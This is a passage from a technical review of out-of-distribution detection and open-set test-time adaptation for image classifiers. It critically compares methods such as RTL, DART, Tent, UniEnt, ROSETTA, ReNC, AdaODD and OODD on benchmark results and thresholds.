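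The results on real data are also mixed. RTL++ reduced softmax's miss rate by a further eight points on CIFAR-100 but raised it slightly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the 2022 version of the robust variant did worse than plain regression, 48.3% against 46.8%. Fan and colleagues thought at the time that the linear relation on ImageNet was strong enough for every image to be useful. The 2024 version did slightly better than plain regression, but it used different settings, including a smaller λ and a larger p.

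p is hard to choose because RTL++ drops a fixed share of images whether or not their scores are wrong. In tests on CIFAR-100, performance improved and then got worse as p fell, and an operator without labelled outliers can't tell where it peaks. The 2024 paper also gives conflicting values for ImageNet. Its main text lists p = 95 for softmax and ODIN and p = 90 for energy, while its appendix reverses them.

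### How many images, and of what kind

If there are no more images than independent features, the regression can fit every raw score exactly, and the new scores equal the old ones. With more images, it averages over them. If the raw scores' errors are independent and have equal variance, a standard least-squares result is that the fitted values retain a share r/n of the error variance, where r is the number of independent features and n is the number of images. With r = 128, about 1% remains for 12,000 images, 21% for 600 and 53% for 240.

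The appendix reports how the softmax results change with the number of images, with five familiar images for every outlier. Changes are in percentage points, and a negative change in miss rate or a positive change in AUROC is an improvement.

| Familiar images + outliers | CIFAR-10: miss rate, AUROC | CIFAR-100: miss rate, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 + 2,000 | −38.9, +6.1 | −28.5, +8.8 |
| 1,000 + 200 | −31.7, +4.2 | −19.2, +6.0 |
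| 500 + 100 | −25.2, +2.2 | −12.8, +3.8 |
| 200 + 40 | −11.3, −2.4 | −3.2, +0.2 |
| 100 + 20 | 0.0, −4.9 | 0, 0 |
| 50 + 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The network has 128 features, so the zeros for CIFAR-100 appear where the argument implies they should. On CIFAR-10, the method still changed the scores of 120 images and made them worse, which suggests that the network's features there have fewer than 120 independent directions. Between an exact fit and a useful one, the regression discards some of the real signal but averages out little of the error. Gains are unreliable below about 500 familiar images, and with 200, one metric can show a gain when the other doesn't.

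These numbers depend on the network. At the same ratio of about five images per feature, a network with 2,048 features would need roughly 10,000 images. Compressing the features first reduces the number of images needed, and in 2022 Fan and colleagues compressed their ImageNet network's features to 64. The online version needs the same number of images in total, so it gives a newly deployed system little reliable help at the start.

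RTL's benefit also depends on what share of the images are outliers. With 5,000 images and softmax on CIFAR-10, RTL raised AUROC by 6.1 points when 10% of the images were outliers and by 0.5 points when 80% were. With 90% outliers, AUROC fell by 1.7 points, though FPR95 still improved. Fan and colleagues explain that the regression can't learn what familiar images look like when it has too few of them.

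Outliers are rare in most deployed systems. The appendix gives no sign that this does harm with the softmax score, but with the energy score on CIFAR-100, the gain in AUROC shrank from 4.0 points at 60% outliers to 2.0 at 20%, and became a loss of 0.3 at 10%. The 2022 tests went down to 5% outliers, still far more than many operators would expect.

### What the ranking theorem proves

Fan and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why RTL works. It assumes that some true β ranks every familiar image above every outlier by a margin of at least t. It also assumes that the errors ε_i are independent, average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation ν. (The technical term is "sub-Gaussian".) If

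t/ν > min{2√(2 log(n/δ)), 2√(2r log(2r/δ))}

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted scores also rank every familiar image above every outlier.

This explains little about the CIFAR tests. With their values of n = 12,000, r = 128 and δ = 0.05, the term that contains n is about 10 and the other is about 94, so the condition is that the margin exceeds ten times ν. But the proof of the n term also works for the raw scores, because it uses only the fact that none of the n errors is likely to exceed half the margin, which is equally true before the regression. Under this condition, the raw scores would already rank everything correctly, and RTL would have nothing to improve.

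The term without n could show a real advantage, since it doesn't grow with the number of images. But it is the smaller of the two only when n exceeds δ(2r/δ)^r, which is about 33 million images for four independent features and more than 10⁴⁷³ for 128. Fan and colleagues expect r to be small because deep features tend to lie close to a low-dimensional surface. But r in the theorem is the exact rank of the feature matrix, and features that lie close to a plane but not on it don't have rank two. The r/n argument explains the experiments better, although it concerns the average error and doesn't guarantee a perfect ranking.

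Both arguments assume independent errors, which is doubtful for overconfidence. Suppose all familiar images have the same features, all outliers share an unrelated set, and the familiar images have an average raw score of 3. The regression then gives every image the average raw score of its group. If five outliers have raw scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 5, they all get 2.6, which corrects the one overconfident score. If their raw scores are 2, 5, 5, 5 and 5, they all get 4.4, which raises the one outlier whose raw score was correctly low and ranks every outlier above the average familiar image.

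Scattered mistakes therefore cancel out, but a mistake shared by many similar outliers remains and may spread. The appendix appears to show this second kind of mistake, with RTL wrongly raising the scores of some plants and scenes whose backgrounds resembled those of familiar images. A European sign detector that is overconfident about most Chinese signs could fail the same way, and collecting more Chinese signs wouldn't help.

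### Tests under covariate shift

Fan and colleagues did not apply drift to the familiar images. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, tested RTL on equal numbers of familiar images and outliers. They applied each of the 15 standard corruptions to both groups, as fog would affect both, at the highest severity. The table gives miss rates for softmax without and with RTL, averaged over five outlier datasets.

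| Network and familiar data | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| RegNet, ImageNet | 44.6% → 42.3% | 71.6% → 63.8% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.4% → 64.1% | 89.2% → 86.7% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 70.4% → 40.2% | 89.6% → 84.4% |
| Swin-T, CIFAR-100 | 60.2% → 50.9% | 85.4% → 83.7% |

On CIFAR-100, most of RTL's gain disappeared under corruption. On ImageNet, the gain was larger under corruption than on clean images, but ODIN with no correction from other images missed 59.3% of corrupted outliers, fewer than softmax with RTL. On clean ImageNet images, AUROC fell from 86.9% to 84.2% and the gain was only two points, compared with 30 in Fan and colleagues' tests.

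The two sets of ImageNet results come from different networks and outlier datasets, so they don't contradict each other. Lee, Yang and colleagues also describe RTL as a fit to each batch. If they didn't carry the sums from one batch to the next, the online version can do better than their tests show. Still, the 30-point figure looks like a favourable case.

Their own method, DART, also keeps the network frozen. It tracks two prototypes, the average features of apparently familiar images and of apparent outliers, and scores an image by its distances d_I and d_O to the two:

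score = 1 − d_I / (d_I + d_O)

An image 2 units from the familiar prototype and 6 from the outlier prototype gets a score of 0.75. DART obtains the prototypes by splitting the first batch of images by their softmax scores. For each later batch, it scores the images, splits them into two groups at the score that best separates them, and moves each prototype part of the way towards its group's average. The final score averages the results from several layers, because noise and blur damage different layers.

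Both prototypes can move with the images under fog, and this seems to work well when the outliers form a compact group. On corrupted ImageNet images, DART missed 19.2% of outliers on average, but the miss rate was 2.6% for textures and 68.9% for ImageNet-O, whose images look much more like familiar ones. When Lee, Yang and colleagues mixed all five outlier datasets, AUROC fell to 68.1%. They consider such a mixture unrealistic, since a car is unlikely to encounter medical scans. But a car could encounter many other unrelated outliers, such as a fallen tree, a horse and an unfamiliar sign, and one average may represent them poorly.

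DART can also reverse its familiar and outlier groups. To correct this, every few batches it compares its prototypes with the average features of the images that softmax currently ranks as familiar, and swaps the prototypes if the outlier one is clearly closer. Without this check, detection failed badly on CIFAR-100 images with one type of noise. RTL doesn't have this problem because it never assigns images to groups.

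### Correcting one input at a time

A correction can also work on a single input if an engineer trains it in advance. Engineers usually start with *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one number T so that the softmax probabilities better match the model's accuracy. A *calibrated* model is right on, for example, 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence. Neural networks are mostly overconfident, so the best T is usually above 1, which lowers the confidence of both right and wrong predictions.

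Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, predict a separate temperature for each input x:

p(x) = softmax(z(x) / T(x))

Here z(x) stands for the logits. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 93.6% at T = 1, 99.7% at T = 0.5 and 73.6% at T = 2. The predicted class never changes, because dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order. But two inputs with identical logits can now get different confidences if their features differ, which is impossible with ordinary softmax or a single temperature.

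To predict T(x), a small network (a variational autoencoder) compresses the features into a code and learns a bell-shaped cloud of codes for each class. A second small network takes the log-likelihood of the input's code under every class's cloud and outputs the temperature. An input near the middle of a cloud tends to get a low temperature, and one far from all of them a high one. The engineer trains both parts on labelled images that the classifier hasn't seen, by maximising the probability of the correct class:

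log softmax(z(x)/T(x))_y

If the classifier is right, a lower T raises this quantity. If it is wrong, a higher T usually does, by moving probability away from the wrong answer. (One passage of the paper states these directions the wrong way round, but the derivation has them right.)

Joy and colleagues measured the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence. The table gives the results in percentage points for networks with ordinary training. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the CIFAR counterparts of ImageNet-C.

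| Network and images | No correction | One temperature | One per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, clean CIFAR-10 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| Wide ResNet, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 24.3 | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| Wide ResNet, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 18.6 | 12.3 | 12.2 |

On corrupted images, most of the improvement comes from using any temperature at all. Using a separate temperature for each input clearly helps in only one of the four corrupted cases, and there the result varied by almost two points between training runs. The remaining error is about four times as large as on clean images for CIFAR-100, and roughly ten times as large or more for CIFAR-10.

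Multiplying every confidence by 0.9 might improve a model's calibration without changing how it ranks inputs. Joy and colleagues therefore also measured how well confidence identifies wrong answers, by rejecting the least confident predictions first. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the ResNet-50 scored 94.0 out of 100 on this measure without correction, 93.6 with a single temperature for all inputs and 94.0 with one per input. On Tiny-ImageNet, per-input temperatures raised the score by about 1.4 points over no correction. All the test images belonged to known classes, so these results don't establish that the method detects outliers. It could well give outliers high temperatures, since their codes may lie far from every class, but it has learned nothing about such codes from its training images.

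The per-input correction is as repeatable as a post-hoc score. It needs labelled images in advance and can't learn from the stream, but it works from the first input because it doesn't need a batch. RTL learns from the stream without labelled images, but it needs a batch before it can correct any scores.

### A better ranking doesn't make an old threshold valid

RTL's large gains are in ranking. Researchers calculate FPR95 at a new threshold chosen using the true labels, whereas a deployed system still has the threshold set for the raw scores.

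Fitted values usually vary less than the raw scores they are fitted to, which makes the old threshold particularly unreliable. Suppose familiar images have raw scores with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and the harder outliers from the earlier example have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.355 gives 5% false alarms and misses 36% of outliers. If recalibration moves the means to 3.6 and 2.4 and reduces both standard deviations to 0.4, FPR95 improves from 36% to 9%, at a new threshold of 2.94. An operator who turned on the correction for its better FPR95 but kept the old threshold would see false alarms fall to about 0.1% and missed outliers rise from 36% to 54%.

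Setting a new threshold once may not be enough either, because the weights β̂ depend on the batch, and a threshold that was right for one batch's weights can be wrong for the next. The operator could freeze β̂ and choose a threshold on stored familiar images, but if those images are clear and today's are foggy, the false-alarm rate in fog remains unknown.

DART's automatic split doesn't solve the problem because it finds the point that best divides a batch into two groups, not the point that gives 5% false alarms. It divides even a batch without outliers, so alarms based on the split would flag many familiar images in that batch. Calibrated confidence also becomes unreliable under drift, as the errors of 11 to 12 points on corrupted images show. To know how many familiar images a threshold rejects today, the operator needs information about which of today's images are familiar, for example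 from people who label some of them as the scores change.

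## Does adapting to familiar classes weaken the detection of unknown ones?

Correcting a frozen model's scores doesn't help it classify a pedestrian in fog, so an operator may still want to update the weights. But the ImageNet-C tests of Tent, EATA and SAR contained only known classes. A real stream can also contain unknown classes, and the same fog affects both. *Open-set test-time adaptation* means adapting on such a stream to classify shifted images of known classes correctly while still rejecting images of unknown ones.

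Adapting with Tent can weaken the detection of unknown classes because it lowers the entropy of every prediction. Suppose a classifier trained on European road signs gives a Chinese sign a 60% probability of being a stop sign. A softmax-based detector would probably flag the sign as unknown, but Tent's updates raise that probability. After enough updates, the detector may be unable to tell the Chinese sign from a real stop sign.

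### How the entropy loss erodes the signal

Uncertain images tend to change the weights most. By the two-class formula from the example of Tent's collapse, the slope of the entropy is 0.05 in magnitude when the larger probability is 99% and 0.22 when it is 80%. Outliers are more often among the less certain images, so they may influence the update disproportionately.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, describe a second mechanism. Ignoring any bias term, the logit of class y is

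ψ_y = ‖w_y‖ ‖a‖ cos θ_y

where a is the feature vector, w_y holds the head's weights for the class, and θ_y is the angle between them. Tent doesn't change w_y. Zhao and colleagues argue that it therefore raises confidence mainly by making the feature vectors longer, and in their measurements the vectors did grow steadily during adaptation.

Longer feature vectors make outliers look more familiar too. Suppose a familiar image has the logits (4, 1, 0) and an outlier has (2, 1, 0). Their largest class probabilities are 93.6% and 66.5%, so a threshold of 90% separates them. If every feature triples, these probabilities rise to almost 100% and 95%, and the detector accepts both as familiar. The familiar image still scores higher, but the old threshold no longer separates the two.

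Adaptation can also make scores worse at ranking unknown inputs against familiar ones. On equal numbers of corrupted CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, Zhao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 81.7% and an AUROC of 77.9% for the frozen network. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics raised these to 84.2% and 80.4%. Tent, which adds the entropy loss, scored below the frozen network on both, at 79.4% and 65.4%. On three other datasets, new statistics again improved both measures, and Tent again had a lower AUROC than new statistics alone. The drop in AUROC therefore seems to come from the entropy loss rather than from adaptation in general.

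### Filters that try to keep outliers out

Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, proposed a filter that later papers call OSTTA. It runs both the original model and the adapted one on every image. If c is the class that the original model predicts, OSTTA learns from the image only when

p_adapted(c) ≥ p_original(c)

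and otherwise leaves it out of the entropy loss. All images share the same weights, so one image's confidence also depends on the updates from the others. Correct predictions of "cat" produce similar gradients and reinforce one another. A house number that the model mistakes for a cat pulls in a different direction, and its confidence often falls even though its own loss pushes it up. The test has little to go on at first, when the two models are still almost the same.

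In a stream that was half outliers, the frozen model misclassified 18.3% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Tent's error was 27.8% after one pass through the 15 corruptions and 85.2% after 50 passes. With the filter, Tent's error was 14.9% after one pass and 15.8% after 50. But updating only the normalisation statistics gave 15.7%, and across three datasets, this method and filtered Tent had the same average error after 50 passes, 40.5%. Over many passes, the filter seems to prevent harm more than it helps the model learn.

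Lee, Das and colleagues also measured detection after those 50 passes of Tent. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 50.8%, about the same as guessing, while the change in confidence between the original and adapted models reached 83.5%. They don't report a score for the frozen model, but the 77.9% above comes from the same pair of datasets and a network with the same frozen accuracy. An operator who keeps the original model running could use it for detection and the adapted model only for classification, so an adapted detector is worth using only if it beats the frozen score.

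*SoTTA* (2023) stores only images whose largest softmax probability is above a cut-off, and adapts only on those. An outlier can therefore be stored if the model is overconfident about it.

UniEnt, from *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), also learns from suspected outliers. It measures how close each image's features are to the nearest class prototype, fits two bell curves to these values and assigns each image to one of them. It then lowers the entropy of the model's predictions on apparently familiar images and raises it on suspected outliers. A variant, UniEnt+, uses estimated probabilities for the split. If UniEnt mistakes a familiar image for an outlier, it makes the model less certain about that image, whereas OSTTA loses one training example.

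Adding UniEnt to Tent lowers accuracy when a stream contains no outliers. In Zhao and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10-C alone, accuracy was 81.7% for the frozen model, 85.9% with Tent and 83.3% with Tent and UniEnt. UniEnt probably lowers accuracy because fitting two bell curves splits a batch into two groups even when it contains only one kind of image.

### What the benchmark found

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, compared these methods with SAR and Tent, which Shelhamer co-wrote. They applied the most severe corruptions to both familiar images and outliers, and made each batch half outliers. On CIFAR-10-C, they reset the model after each corruption.

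The table gives accuracy, AUROC and FPR95, in that order. "Sigmoid" marks a modified output layer that Li and Shelhamer propose.

| Method | House numbers as outliers (SVHN-C) | Other object classes as outliers (CIFAR-100-C) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 81.7% / 77.9% / 79.5% | 81.7% / 77.6% / 77.2% |
| Tent | 85.3% / 70.0% / 82.7% | 87.2% / 77.0% / 75.1% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% / 68.1% / 88.8% | 86.7% / 77.7% / 78.6% |
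| OSTTA | 85.1% / 74.5% / 79.9% | 86.7% / 77.6% / 75.0% |
| SAR | 85.5% / 80.9% / 75.2% | 86.8% / 80.3% / 78.1% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% / 87.2% / 61.3% | 85.6% / 81.5% / 79.4% |
| Frozen model, sigmoid | 81.5% / 80.6% / 75.1% | 81.5% / 78.4% / 78.1% |
| Tent, sigmoid | 85.1% / 83.0% / 72.1% | 86.1% / 81.4% / 74.9% |

Whether adaptation weakens the detection of unknown classes depends on the method and on the outliers. With house numbers as outliers, Tent was 3.5 points more accurate than the frozen model, but its AUROC was almost 8 points lower. SoTTA and OSTTA, which are meant to handle outliers, also had a lower AUROC than the frozen model. UniEnt raised AUROC by more than 9 points and also improved accuracy. SAR improved both too, although it has only a simple entropy filter. With CIFAR-100-C as outliers, Tent raised accuracy by 5.5 points and hardly changed detection.

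Even with a better AUROC, choosing a threshold means trading correct classification of familiar images against rejection of unknown ones. UniEnt classifies 84.6% of the familiar images correctly if it never rejects an image. At the entropy threshold with the best balance, it rejects 89.5% of the house numbers, but only 65.2% of the familiar images are both accepted and correctly classified. Li and Shelhamer report no result for the frozen model in this comparison. They got the same thresholds when they chose them on four other types of corruption. This suggests that a threshold can carry over to new drift, but choosing it still requires labelled outliers.

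They also tested each method's own filter on the house numbers.

| Filter | Familiar images accepted and correctly classified | Outliers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | 81.9% | 9.0% |
| OSTTA | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| SoTTA | 61.4% | 68.0% |
| UniEnt | 68.5% | 77.0% |

We can use these figures to roughly estimate the share of outliers among the images each method learns from. OSTTA accepts 47% of the outliers and between 52% and 67% of the familiar images, depending on how many misclassified ones it lets through. Outliers therefore make up 41% to 48% of the images it accepts, compared with 50% with no filter. The same calculation gives 30% to 34% for SoTTA and 21% to 25% for UniEnt. OSTTA's filter may do better later in a long run, when the adapted model differs more from the original, but here Li and Shelhamer reset the model after every corruption.

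### More outliers, and outliers in bursts

On ImageNet-C, Li and Shelhamer used a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation and didn't reset it between corruptions. The outliers were corrupted images from ImageNet-O, which resemble the known classes. The three figures in each cell are for batches with 25%, 50% and 75% outliers.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.2% / 18.2% / 18.2% | 43.5% / 43.5% / 43.5% |
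| Tent | 7.2% / 5.6% / 4.0% | 45.2% / 42.7% / 39.2% |
| Tent, sigmoid | 8.3% / 7.0% / 5.8% | 45.0% / 45.2% / 45.1% |
| SoTTA | 4.8% / 3.9% / 2.7% | 47.0% / 47.1% / 42.2% |
| OSTTA | 40.1% / 38.3% / 35.0% | 43.8% / 43.0% / 41.9% |
| UniEnt | 36.7% / 35.5% / 32.4% | 47.2% / 50.1% / 53.6% |

The frozen detector is worse than guessing here, with an FPR95 of 95.8%, so there is little detection ability for adaptation to weaken. OSTTA doubles the frozen model's accuracy and leaves detection about as poor as before. Outliers are not the main cause of Tent's collapse, since its accuracy was only 9.6% even without them.

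Accuracy fell as the share of outliers grew, but UniEnt's AUROC rose from 47.2% to 53.6%, perhaps because it had more outliers to learn from. This rise contradicts Li and Shelhamer's statement that all the detection metrics get worse too. UniEnt still missed 92.6% of outliers at the usual threshold.

They also sent outliers in bursts, with one, two or three batches of outliers between batches of familiar images, and concluded that this has little effect on existing methods. In their results, the overall share of outliers seems to matter more than the arrangement, at least for OSTTA and UniEnt. When outliers made up 75% of the stream, UniEnt's accuracy was 32.5% with three outlier batches for every familiar one and 32.4% with the same share mixed into each batch. OSTTA's was 35.1% and 35.0%. The arrangement did affect SAR. With equal numbers of familiar images and outliers, its accuracy was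 26.3% in mixed batches and 13.9% in alternating ones, probably because batch normalisation computes some of its statistics from outliers alone when the batches alternate.

SAR did much better on a vision transformer with layer normalisation. Accuracy stayed between 53.7% and 55.6% and AUROC between 68.5% and 71.0% at all three shares. Niu and colleagues measured 29.9% accuracy for a frozen transformer. Li and Shelhamer don't report the AUROC of their transformer without adaptation, so the good detection may come more from the network than from the adaptation.

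UniEnt also lost its lead in detection when the drift changed from corruption to artistic style. On paintings, toys and cartoons of ImageNet classes, its AUROC was 39.2%, while SoTTA's was 78.0%. This test has no result for a frozen model either, but it shows that choosing a method from the CIFAR results alone would be risky.

### Letting the model choose no class

The sigmoid baseline replaces softmax with a separate probability for each class:

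p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_i))

These probabilities needn't add up to one, so a Chinese sign can get a low value for every European class. The change requires retraining the last layer on the original training data. With retraining, Li and Shelhamer kept the accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images at 93.9%, compared with 89.3% without it.

Minimising entropy with softmax has to favour some class, whereas with sigmoids it raises probabilities that are already above 0.5 and lowers those below. If an outlier's largest probability is 0.3, Tent's update pushes all its probabilities towards zero, so the model rejects it more confidently. This probably explains why Tent with sigmoids raised AUROC on the house numbers from 80.6% to 83.0%, while ordinary Tent lowered it. An outlier whose largest probability starts at 0.7 is still pushed towards one, which makes it look more like a known class.

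By the same reasoning, entropy should be a poor score for this model, because a confident rejection and a confident acceptance both have low entropy. At the best-balanced thresholds, entropy rejected 60.7% of the house numbers, while the largest probability rejected 79.7% and also kept more of the familiar images. On ImageNet-C, however, sigmoids didn't stop Tent from collapsing.

### Separating the two objectives

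Zhao and colleagues observe that no filter reliably separates familiar images from outliers. Even the best possible entropy threshold correctly sorted only 76% of familiar images and outliers on CIFAR-10-C, and 67% on ImageNet-C. Because of these errors, UniEnt raises the entropy of some familiar images and lowers that of some outliers. Zhao and colleagues' method, ROSETTA, keeps entropy minimisation but replaces entropy maximisation with two other losses.

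An *angular loss* applies to the images that appear familiar. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between an image's features and the prototype of its predicted class. If the prototype points along (1, 0) and an image has features (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. Doubling the features to (6, 8) doubles the logit but leaves the loss at 0.4, while rotating them to (4, 3) lowers the loss to 0.2. The model can therefore reduce this loss by turning the features toward the prototype, but not by lengthening them.

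The *norm loss* for suspected outliers is the sum of the absolute values of their features. Minimising it shrinks the features and makes the predicted class probabilities more uniform. If the filter wrongly flags a familiar image as an outlier, shrinking its features evenly lowers the model's confidence but usually doesn't change the predicted class.

The table gives accuracy, AUROC and FPR95. The outliers are SVHN-C for the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-O-C for the other two.

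| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 81.7% / 77.9% / 79.5% | 53.3% / 60.6% / 95.0% | 22.3% / 53.8% / 93.4% | 28.2% / 49.6% / 94.7% |
| New statistics | 84.2% / 80.4% / 76.8% | 57.2% / 72.5% / 84.3% | 37.0% / 61.1% / 90.9% | 43.6% / 55.9% / 93.4% |
| Tent | 79.4% / 65.4% / 95.9% | 54.7% / 65.0% / 94.8% | 29.0% / 49.8% / 96.0% | 45.8% / 51.3% / 96.5% |
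| Tent + UniEnt | 84.3% / 92.3% / 36.7% | 59.1% / 89.3% / 51.1% | 37.2% / 63.9% / 89.7% | 47.5% / 56.3% / 95.2% |
| Tent + ROSETTA | 84.3% / 93.8% / 29.9% | 59.4% / 91.5% / 37.3% | 37.3% / 64.0% / 88.5% | 48.0% / 57.4% / 95.1% |

On the CIFAR datasets, ROSETTA is far better than the frozen model on every measure. But UniEnt already provides most of that gain, and UniEnt+ comes within 1.5 points of ROSETTA's AUROC on all four datasets. On ImageNet-C, ROSETTA improves the frozen model's accuracy by almost 20 points and its AUROC by almost 8, yet FPR95 gets slightly worse. New statistics alone have a better FPR95 there, with no loss function at all. (Tent keeps 45.8% accuracy in this test and 5.6% in Li and Shelhamer's. The two used differently trained networks, so their ImageNet results aren't directly comparable.)

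The norm loss also brings back some of the trade-off that the method is meant to remove. On CIFAR-10-C, adding it to the other losses raised AUROC from 85.6% to 93.8% but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 84.3%. The loss relies on outliers having shorter feature vectors than familiar images, but early in adaptation on Tiny-ImageNet-C the outliers had longer ones, which Zhao and colleagues do not explain.

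Some of the evidence comes from real changes of setting, in videos of cartoon characters, animals and people performing actions. A frozen model trained on cartoons and tested on people had an accuracy of 61.4% and an AUROC of 67.7% for detecting unknown classes. An adaptation method for video and sound with ROSETTA's losses added reached 66.7% and 82.3%. When the test videos showed animals instead, detection improved but accuracy didn't.

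### Moving the class prototypes

*Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a pattern called *neural collapse*. Late in training, the features of each class gather tightly around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and the head's weights for each class line up with its average. If a model has reached this state, the head's weights can serve as prototypes, so an operator doesn't need the training data to calculate them.

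Their method, ReNC, processes each batch in three steps:

1. Measure the cosine distance from each image's features to the nearest prototype, and split the batch at the distance that leaves the least variation within the two groups.
2. Label the distant group as unknown and leave it out of the update.
3. On the remaining images, lower the entropy, encourage a balanced mix of predicted classes, and pull features and prototypes towards each other.

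ReNC moves a class prototype further when more images in the batch belong to that class, and leaves it in place when the class is absent. Removing the entropy and balance terms lowered the combined score by at most 1.3 points in 18 of 19 cases. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from moving the prototypes, which may help ReNC avoid some of the damage that entropy minimisation does.

The theory fits small datasets better than large ones. One of Lin and colleagues' measures is 0 when the head's weights and the class averages match perfectly, and about 1.41 when they are unrelated. It is 0.25 for CIFAR-10, 0.62 for CIFAR-100 and 1.20 for ImageNet. They regard all three models as collapsed, which is hard to accept for the ImageNet model.

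Each result in the next table gives the share of familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly, followed by the share of outliers that it rejects.

| Familiar images and outliers | Frozen model | ReNC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C and SVHN | 63.5% / 90.9% | 77.0% / 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C | 61.3% / 76.6% | 70.3% / 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C and SVHN | 26.3% / 91.7% | 41.0% / 78.2% |
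| ImageNet-C and SVHN | 11.6% / 82.0% | 36.7% / 97.9% |

On CIFAR-100-C, ReNC accepts and correctly classifies many more familiar images, but its miss rate rises from 8.3% to 21.8%. A looser threshold would have the same two effects, and Lin and colleagues report no AUROC or FPR95 that could show how much the ranking improved. On ImageNet-C, both figures clearly improve, but the outliers there were random noise, handwritten digits and house numbers, which are much easier to tell from photographs of objects than the ImageNet-O images in the other two papers.

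### Do the newer methods answer the criticism?

ROSETTA shows that a model can improve both accuracy and detection, at least when the outliers are images of house numbers. ReNC improves both in some cases but trades one for the other in the rest. Neither method makes the filter reliable. ROSETTA reduces the harm from wrong assignments, and ReNC still depends on splitting each batch correctly, which becomes difficult when outliers are rare.

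The tests also leave out the harder streams in Li and Shelhamer's benchmark. Both papers vary the number of outliers from one for every five familiar images to one for every one, so outliers are never the majority, and neither paper tests bursts. Within that range on CIFAR-100-C, ROSETTA's chance of both classifying a random familiar image correctly and ranking it above a random outlier stayed between 56.6% and 57.5%, compared with about 40% for the frozen model. UniEnt+ did about equally well, at 56.3% to 57.6%.

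## What happens when a detector learns from its own decisions?

UniEnt and ROSETTA use suspected outliers to adjust a network's weights. Memory-bank detectors keep the network frozen and store the features of past inputs, so an unknown object is easier to recognise the second time. For example, a car that has stored one Chinese sign as an outlier can compare later signs with it. But nobody labels the inputs, so the detector's own decisions determine what is stored, and a wrong decision can distort later scores.

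### AdaODD: stored inputs with weights

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, extended the nearest-neighbour score to learn from the stream. Their method, AdaODD, starts with the features of the training images, each rescaled to length 1 and with a weight of 1. For a new input with features z, it works as follows:

1. Find the k nearest stored vectors z_i, with weights s_i, and calculate the score S = −(1/k) Σ_i s_i ‖z − z_i‖.
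2. Flag the input if S is below a threshold λ, which accepts 95% of familiar images.
3. If S is below γλ, store the input as a likely outlier with a larger weight κ.
4. If S is above λ/γ, store it as a likely familiar input with a weight of 1.

Because λ is negative, a margin γ above 1 keeps inputs near the threshold out of the store. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues set γ to 1, so the detector stores almost every input.

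Without the larger weight κ, storing an outlier would raise the scores of similar outliers. In one of the paper's examples, k is 1 and the threshold is −1. An outlier 1.41 units from the nearest training vector scores −1.41, and the detector flags it. If the store already holds another outlier 0.71 units away, the score rises to −0.71 and the detector accepts the input. With κ = 5, the score is about −3.5 and the detector flags it again. But the weight can't correct for very close matches, so an outlier 0.1 units from the stored one scores −0.5 and passes. With a larger k, the store must hold many near-copies before such an outlier passes, but a car's camera could supply them by filming the same fallen tree in dozens of successive frames.

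AdaODD reduced the average miss rate from 30.8% with frozen nearest neighbours to 7.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 54.0% to 16.0% on ImageNet. These streams contained only outliers, so the detector could not mistakenly store a familiar image as an outlier. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored familiar images again after adaptation. On ImageNet, the detector wrongly flagged 6.9% of them as outliers, up from 5%.

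The miss rate stayed at about 7% when familiar CIFAR-10 images were shuffled together with each of four outlier datasets, and adding noise to the familiar images hardly changed it. However, noise on familiar images is mainly likely to cause false alarms, and the results of the noise test cover only missed outliers.

### OODD: a queue of likely outliers

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, keep familiar features and suspected outliers in separate stores. The familiar store never changes. To build it, they take several random crops of each training image, keep the one that the classifier is most confident about, and store the features of the most confident half in each class. During use, the method works as follows:

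1. Calculate S_in, the cosine similarity between the input and its K-th most similar familiar vector.
2. Add the input to a queue of suspected outliers if there is room, or if S_in is lower than the highest such score in the queue. In a full queue, the input replaces the entry with that highest score.
3. Calculate S_out, which is minus the similarity between the input and its fifth most similar stored outlier.
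4. Use S_in + S_out as the final score.

Suppose a European sign has S_in = 0.8 and a Chinese one 0.7, and their similarities to the stored outliers are 0.3 and 0.8. Subtracting the similarities gives final scores of 0.5 and −0.1, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.6. Yang and colleagues fill part of the outlier store in advance with low-confidence crops of training images so that the first scores aren't erratic.

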